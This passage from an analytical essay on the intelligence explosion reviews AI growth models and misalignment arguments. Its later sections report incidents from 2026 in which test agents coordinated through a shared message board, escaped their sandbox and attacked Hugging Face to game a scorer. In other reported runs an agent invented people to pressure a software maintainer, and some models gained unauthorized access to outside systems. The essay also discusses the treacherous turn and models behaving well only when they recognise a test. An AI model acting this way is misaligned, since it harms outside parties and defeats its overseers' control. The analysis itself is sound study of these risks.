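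Walsh's other objections are weaker. He borrowed Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog and said it still would not play chess. Yampolskiy speculated that a dog might learn the game if it had thousands of years to practise. A better reply is that the machine would already match a human researcher. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered the same millionfold speed advantage that Vinge had given his imprisoned machine.

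Walsh also saw no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. Yampolskiy answered with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. But an ordinary laptop is equally universal in this sense and has never redesigned itself. The human level matters instead because a machine at that level could take over the work AI researchers now do.

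Finally, Walsh pointed to limits that no intelligence can overcome. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. Others need so much more computation as they grow that faster machines hardly help. If each added item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. People have the same limits and still built computers. Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that a superintelligence wouldn't need to solve such problems, and that physical limits may be far above the human level.

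### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad also cites the history of drug research. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, and even a mild decline compounds. If each round of self-improvement brings a gain 5% smaller than the one before, the fiftieth gain will be about 8% of the first, and all the gains together will never exceed 20 times the first.

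He also expects bottlenecks. If machines made nine tenths of a research project instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would go only ten times faster. Manufacturing could be one bottleneck, because factories can't suddenly produce a thousand times as many chips. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with parts only about ten atoms across.

The best answer to the argument from drug research appears in a comment on the online summary. The commenter grants that each doubling of intelligence may be harder than the last, but argues that the machines' research output could grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, while machines that are twice as capable do twice as much research a year. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, and growth accelerates. If each doubling took three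 times as much research, it would take one and a half times as long, and growth would slow. The history of medicine offers evidence about how the difficulty grows but little about how much each advance could speed up the next, because a new drug does not increase the research capacity of the laboratory that found it.

Thorstad argues that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled 25 times in 50 years, a 33-million-fold increase, but he finds it implausible that computers are now 33 million times as intelligent as they were then. He reports that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

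But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker one. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its rating grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Thorstad can fairly reply that people who predict enormous gains in intelligence should say how to measure them. The commenter avoids the question by counting research labour instead. If AI supplied thousands of times as much intellectual work as people do, the consequences could be immense even if no single machine were thousands of times as intelligent as a person.

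Thorstad also argues that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Another commenter asked why the growth must last, since a few days of it might be enough to leave people behind. A reply compared a short burst to the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. This counters the claim that machines would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but does little to address concerns about machines that are only somewhat more capable.

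### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same contest between effort and difficulty as a formula. The rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

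Bostrom worked through a case in which a team of constant strength doubles a machine's intelligence, I, every 18 months. Constant effort can produce this exponential growth only if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. If the machine then matches the whole team's ability and joins the work, its own effort grows with its intelligence, and modelled intelligence reaches infinity after another 18 months. Once the machine does most of the work, effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance to 1/I, which gives dI/dt = I², the k = 2 case above.

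The result depends on falling recalcitrance, and Thorstad thinks the history of computing suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. If 25 doublings in hardware have brought only modest gains in intelligence, each gain has been getting harder to achieve. He grants that recalcitrance might drop for a while, for example after engineers first managed to copy a human brain, but sees no reason for it to keep falling.

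*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) showed that how intelligence grows depends heavily on whether recalcitrance rises. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence increases by a fixed amount each year, so there is no explosion.

Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, argued that recalcitrance is high for one essential skill, prediction. He imagined a machine that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because by definition these are whatever it believed before seeing any evidence. The remaining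 way to improve would be to get better data, which it would have to collect from the outside world.

A ceiling on accuracy or speed is no obstacle to a machine that starts far below it, and Benthall did not estimate how far below it a machine would start. He also treats starting assumptions too strictly. Engineers often improve the assumptions built into a learning program by trying several designs and keeping the one that works best. His framework would count those trials as data, so the improvement is possible. His strongest point is that a machine cannot get all the data it needs just by thinking. Benthall did not consider his argument decisive, but concluded that policymakers should worry more about who can collect and store data.

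*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) develops the point about data with a simulation. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, treats intelligence as the ability to pick the most promising hypothesis to test next. Intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests but doesn't make any test shorter. When each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might compared with digital ones, the time needed by even a perfect chooser rose from 9.4 units to 902. The simulation leaves out a machine's ability to invent quicker tests, so it probably overstates the delay. Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck is much weaker for purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital.

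### Could one project race ahead?

Even if machines improve themselves rapidly, it matters whether one project leaves everyone else behind or many advance together. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could start small and overtake the rest of the world. In a passage Luuk quotes, he wrote that after a critical point, self-improvement would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

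Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Once each splitting atom set off an average of 1.0006 further splits, the reaction doubled every two minutes. He expected AI to cross a similar threshold when it became good enough to rewrite itself. He also argued that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, because human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet people build spacecraft.

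Hanson accepted that AI might greatly speed up the whole economy but doubted that the growth would stay in one place. He argued that useful knowledge consists mostly of many small discoveries, and that no single team makes more than a fraction of them. Firms buy tools from one another, hire each other's staff and copy good ideas. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse in the 1960s while trying to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The inventions spread widely, but his laboratory did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the most important component unchanged, the human brain using them.

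The growth model helps explain why Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed. Suppose two projects follow the same equation and one starts 10% ahead. With k = 1, it stays 10% ahead forever, and with k below 1, its percentage lead shrinks. With k = 2, the leader reaches infinity at time 0.91, when its rival has only reached 11 times its starting level. Yudkowsky expected strong feedback and little leakage between projects. Hanson expected each project to depend on the others, in which case no project follows its own curve.

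So far the evidence mostly favours Hanson. Language models learned from vast amounts of text that other people wrote, and several companies have built comparable systems, at a cost no small team could afford. But Yudkowsky was right that one general design could learn many skills, and the leading companies still hope to gain a permanent lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that once AI systems help build smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

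### Can researchers replace computing power?

That possibility depends partly on the supply of computer chips, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first estimate of how serious this bottleneck is at leading AI companies.

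The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by planning their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon add almost nothing without more computing power. At zero, they add nothing at all, like extra drivers without extra cars.

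In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. F is research effort, which combines researchers with computing power. φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips. If those researchers can replace computing power, F grows in proportion to A, and the rate of progress is proportional to A^(φ+λ), so k equals φ + λ. If they can't, F reaches a limit and k falls to φ. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, but if it were, a fixed team of humans could have caused one without AI, which they find implausible.

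They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for training. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing, and fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity. The idea is to see how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using six times as much computing per employee, σ is about 2.6.

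This equation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power. But bigger models may need bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. That version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

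The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same trend. Over the decade, the share of research costs spent on wages fell and the share spent on computing rose. The price of a single calculation fell, which suggests that companies were replacing staff with cheap computing. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent more on computing even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't manage without it.

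The data are too weak to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the estimate of −0.10 deserves very little weight. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. That is below the crucial value of 1, though within the margin of error.

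An elasticity below 1 would not rule out a large burst of progress. If researchers and computing power start out equally important, an unlimited supply of researchers could multiply research effort by at most 2 with an elasticity of 0.5, and by at most 16 with an elasticity of 0.8. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a passage in which the research group Epoch AI says that bottlenecks would eventually stop a software-driven acceleration if the inputs are complementary, but that nobody has a good estimate of how soon.

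Companies might also find ways around the bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that researchers could learn more from small experiments, make experiments cheaper or look for improvements that need no experiments.

### Estimates from 2026

Economists usually combine φ and λ into a single number, the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ). This is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. As long as φ is below 1, this number is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. With fully automated research and no bottlenecks, returns above 1 would lead to accelerating progress even if companies bought no more chips.

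Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects earlier estimates of this figure, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The two estimates for computer vision are 1.2 and 1.26. Most of the estimates have margins of error that include 1.

All these estimates may be too high. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that some apparent gains in software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for example, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than it has.

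Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on a given number of chips. Earlier models had combined the two. If only efficiency improved, people would still struggle with the tasks that machines can't do, while progress in capability alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

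He puts the returns on capability at 3.45, based on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86, both in logarithms, and gets 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His model leaves out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, which could make an explosion less likely.

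In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress already sustains itself. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper, which describes the findings of their 2025 study as inconclusive. The group measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They put the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs were both tripling each year, and estimate that each one-unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. Progress therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

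The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points after the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, and its engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If AI had made no difference at the start, the average gain was 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity. In the paper's view, even fourfold is an exaggeration, but the effect of each point has also been growing, so the average may understate the current figure.

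This result is compatible with Tadepalli's. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much today's AI adds to research that still depends heavily on people, while Tadepalli asks what would happen if automation continued at its recent pace. Both put the returns to research close to 1, so a small error could change either answer. Tadepalli finds that the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all his other inputs combined. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how much computing power their newest models need for a fixed task.

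An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, but improve more slowly at less orderly work. Progress could also come in spurts, each ending when the bottleneck shifts to a part of the process that machines can't improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody knows when such frictions would set in, and recommends tracking them.

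Other models let the supply of chips grow too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, better chip designs alone about 65%, and the production of more chips alone about 80%. These figures are judgments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. That is very fast by economic standards, but Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. Factories take years to build, so only software could improve that quickly, and the estimates for software alone are closest to the threshold.

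## Why a runaway AI might harm people: the argument and the incidents

Models of growth estimate how fast machines might improve, but not what they would then do. Like Joy, people who fear a runaway AI mostly accept that machines will become far more capable than people, but deny that this will turn out well for us. They argue that a very capable machine could harm people without hating anyone or even being conscious, if it pursues something different from what its makers intended. Researchers call this mismatch misalignment.

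### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

The argument starts from what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach goals, whatever they are. The methods that make a chess program good at winning would make it just as good at losing if its programmer reversed the scoring.

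Some philosophers reply that an intelligent enough mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. But people often know what is right and do something else, so a machine might too. A better reply is that the thesis only concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Engineers don't pick goals at random, and today's AI models learn from human writing, so their goals may be closer to ours than the thesis suggests.

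In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky warned both optimists and pessimists against assuming that a machine will do something just because it can. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. It is the same mistake to assume that a machine will cure every disease or kill everyone because it is able to.

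In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to explain why an AI might harm people. He argued that machines with very different goals would tend to take the same few steps toward them: protecting themselves, acquiring resources, improving their own abilities and stopping people from changing their goals. Without special precautions, he wrote, a robot built to play chess, for example, would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this would help it play more chess.

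A machine's particular goal hardly affects whether it would benefit from resisting shutdown. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of finishing its task, and the only risk is that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would raise the chance to 100%, whether the task is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand. But if people would catch the attempt half the time and shut the machine down, its chance would drop to 50%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch helps only if the risk of getting caught is below 10%.

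A machine could therefore obey while it is weak and resist once it is strong, without any change in its goal. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a machine that planned to resist later would also behave well. The reasoning assumes that the machine's goal concerns future results and doesn't include deferring to people, and that the machine considers plans such as disabling its off switch. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that designers could counteract.

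A mistake in an AI's goal also does more harm when the AI is more powerful. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and does so by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky used a real proposal to train a machine on pictures of happy faces. A weak machine trained this way might tell jokes, but a powerful one might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiles. Such a machine would not hate people, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

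The harm a small error does depends on the kind of error. Suppose a machine chooses the plan with the highest score, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error of the same typical size. If both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring plan out of a million will typically be about three times as far above average in true value as the best-scoring plan out of ten, so a more powerful search still helps. If huge errors are much more common than huge values, the top plan will probably have won because of its error, and its true value will be about average. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples assume a worse kind of error, in which whatever people forgot to mention uses up matter and energy that could raise the score, so the highest-scoring plan sacrifices it. This is plausible for a goal without limits, such as producing as many smiles as possible, but much less so for a goal the machine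 can finish.

Designers usually fix such errors by watching what goes wrong and trying again. Bostrom argued that this doesn't work for disasters that leave nobody to learn from them.

### Training for one thing and getting another

Modern AI makes the problem harder in one respect, because developers don't write its goals into it directly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described AI models as grown rather than crafted. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. Developers can't yet read a model's numbers well enough to tell which goals it has.

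Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Evolution gave them a taste for sugar because sweet food supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for would hardly have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that a superintelligence trained to be helpful would probably end up pursuing something strange, in a world where people served no purpose.

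The analogy is limited because developers can, to some extent, look ahead, inspect what they have made and correct particular faults, which evolution could not do. They can also train a model directly on the behaviour they want, while evolution had no way to reward an understanding of genes. The claim that training often fails to produce the intended goals is therefore much better supported than the certainty of extinction in the book's title. Extinction would also require that the wrong goals conflict seriously with human survival, that developers fail to notice in time, and that the machine can defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

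### Kurzweil's merger as a safeguard

Kurzweil accepted more of this argument than his critics usually notice. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that no purely technical strategy could guarantee friendly machines, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. He hoped instead that if people foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, machines that develop from human civilization and merge with human brains will reflect those values.

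Yudkowsky and Soares would object that machines do not automatically acquire their builders' values, any more than people came to value what evolution selected for. Merging machines with brains does not avoid the problem, because Kurzweil himself expects a hybrid mind to become almost entirely nonbiological eventually. Its behaviour would then depend mainly on the machine part's goals, which engineers would still have to get right. Merging gradually might work better as a safeguard, if people could notice a bad influence on their thinking and disconnect the machine, but someone whose judgment it had already altered might see nothing wrong.

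### Do machines want anything?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that such fears confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. People have both because we evolved by competing with each other, he wrote, but an intelligent machine need not want to conquer anyone. He found it telling that many prophets of AI imagine a ruthless conqueror and almost none imagine a machine that solves problems without wanting to take over.

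Pinker is right that evolution explains human aggression and that engineers need not copy it. But Bostrom also accepts Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence, and an AI could do harm without any drive to dominate. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot would break into other computers because that would help it play chess.

His other argument is stronger. He thought it incoherent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rearrange matter that didn't know people don't want to be turned into smiles. He wrote that balancing conflicting aims is part of what intelligence means, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine that lacked this ability. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue what its training had rewarded. This was mostly a thought experiment in 2018, but the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for it.

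Agrawal (2026) made the more basic objection that AI systems want nothing. If so, saying that a machine "wants" to survive is misleading. Yet a chess program presumably wants nothing either, and it will still take an undefended queen. The argument from goals requires only a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles until it reaches some result. The objection does weaken the idea that a machine would pursue private plans without being given a task. A system that stops when its task is done has little use for more resources, so it matters how long tasks last and whether systems stay within them.

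The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the singularity distracted people from a nearer danger. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he worried about people giving basically clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. A hospital that relies on a poor diagnostic program could harm patients without any superintelligence. Dennett's concern is well founded, and many of his remedies, such as keeping people skilled enough to check the machines, would also help against a more capable system. But the two dangers can exist together, and "clueless" becomes a less accurate description as machines become more capable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were extremely competent at finding security flaws but had very poor judgment about whether to use them.

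### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running in OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through a long task by itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and made it public. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

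The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which they had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck began leaving messages for others in a shared software service. The agents found unknown flaws in that service, used them to reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a group of computers in OpenAI's own research network.

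Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, agents had worked out how to get the hidden answers without solving the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because a paper they had read led them to expect the scorer to reject it. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the effort did not improve their scores.

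Some agents' reasoning included doubts about what they were doing. One noted that it should not harm real systems and that its instructions did not cover an outside company. It paused, then took another agent's message to go ahead as authorization and continued. Others left the message board after calling the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Pinker argues that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people want. These records show that understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee following it, since at least some agents could describe what their makers wanted and acted against it anyway. Those agents were far less intelligent than the machine Pinker had in mind, so the records don't refute him.

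The breach also resembles part of Omohundro's chess robot example. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Nobody had trained them to want these things for their own sake. The evidence for self-preservation is much weaker. Greenblatt reports that agents recruited "sacrificial" members, which deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the rest. This is consistent with Omohundro's theory, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal, but not with the popular picture of a machine fighting to stay alive.

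### The British test

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests. It had given agents a hacking challenge under conditions that its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. The agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off, so none had to break out of anything.

In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations without permission. The UK's AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly developed software project and invented people online to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The institute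 said it had never before seen deception this severe "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world", as quoted by Out-Law. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

Deception was more central here than in the OpenAI case. Greenblatt found that the OpenAI agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they tried hard to fool the scorer.

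Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its own Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases are easier to excuse than the attack on the maintainer, because the models had received false information. However, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and had later backed away from that explanation (reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have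 handled the matter better.

### Loss of control, cheating or bad security?

People who already feared runaway AI saw the incidents as early examples of it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that humanity may not survive the arrival of agents smarter than any person. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said current models could cause a loss of control.

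Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all". The agents were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson's distinction is useful but offers limited comfort, because the machine in Bostrom's example is also completing a task that a person gave it when it dismantles the solar system. People were protected in July because they could still switch the agents off.

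A more technical explanation is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in ways its designers did not want. In an older example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then rewarded this behaviour. The tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the most persistent ones took the greatest risks.

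Reward hacking explains the breach well, but this explanation supports the darker argument more than it undermines it. OpenAI wanted agents that solve problems and accidentally trained some that pursued high scores by almost any means. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted failures of this general kind, but their prediction that such failures will end in extinction remains untested.

Other critics blame people. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, point to cheating that was rewarded, impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its commercial products use. The company's later tests support this last criticism. The models' tendency to break into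 other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, a team had noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later calculated that its existing system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests.

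Better security would probably have prevented this incident. It might not prevent the next one, because OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Finding every flaw before the agents do gets harder as they improve, although defenders can use the same models to look for flaws.

The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls misalignment incoherent, since people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a weapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack. It adds that people don't agree on which values a machine should share. That disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to design an ideal superintelligence, but it hardly affects these cases. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, neither company wanted the attack, and some of the agents described it as wrong.

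Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI came forward, outside investigators read the transcripts without taking payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI delayed its own research at considerable cost. These facts are hard to reconcile with some people's claim that the breach was a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful.

The three explanations are compatible because each covers a different part of what went wrong. Training rewarded cheating, which gave the agents a reason to look for forbidden help. Weak security and ignored alerts gave them the opportunity. For several days, nobody was effectively in control of what they did. Addressing any of the three could help prevent a repeat, but only the training problem would still exist in a perfectly run laboratory.

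### METR's review of the risk

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers from its models up to July. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe misalignment that its tests had missed.

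Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

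The review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access to private data for a later assessment of the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

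A low risk that depends on models' limited capabilities is reassuring only while those limits last. If the risk were low mainly because of safeguards or good training, it might stay low for the next model. METR's conclusion therefore gives little support to the optimists, who expect machines to become vastly more capable and still be safe. It also doesn't support the view that today's models are about to destroy humanity.

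### From test agents to a superintelligence

The breach at Hugging Face makes it much harder to argue that machines seek unauthorised access and resources mainly in thought experiments and artificial tests, as a sceptic could reasonably have done before 2026. It is a single case, but a single case can refute a claim that something never happens. The breach also shows that such behaviour can come from a dull goal, such as passing a test, in a system that nobody needs to describe as conscious or power-hungry.

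The incidents are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs. AISI found it in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about. Both results may be accurate, because AISI had asked its agents to hack something and connected them to the internet, whereas Anthropic's search included many tests unrelated to hacking, in which a model had less reason to attack anyone. The 700 agents at Hugging Face are not 700 independent cases, since they read one another's messages and copied one another's methods.

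All these incidents occurred in hacking tests that lacked some of the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would behave while helping with accounts or medical research. The Breakthrough Journal essay compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits to learn how it fails before it carries passengers. The comparison is fair as long as the test stays contained, but in July people who had not agreed to take part became targets.

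Extrapolating from these agents to a superintelligence is even harder. They were better than most people at finding software flaws, but they misread how their own test worked, got in each other's way and left a written record of nearly everything. A far more intelligent system would probably make fewer such mistakes. It might understand its instructions better and see no point in cheating, or it might cheat without leaving evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, in which case even a long record of good behaviour would not guarantee that a larger model would behave well.

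Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a later model attacked less often in a test like AISI's, it might be better trained, or it might be better at recognizing the test and behave well only because it expects to be caught.

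## Economic growth as a test

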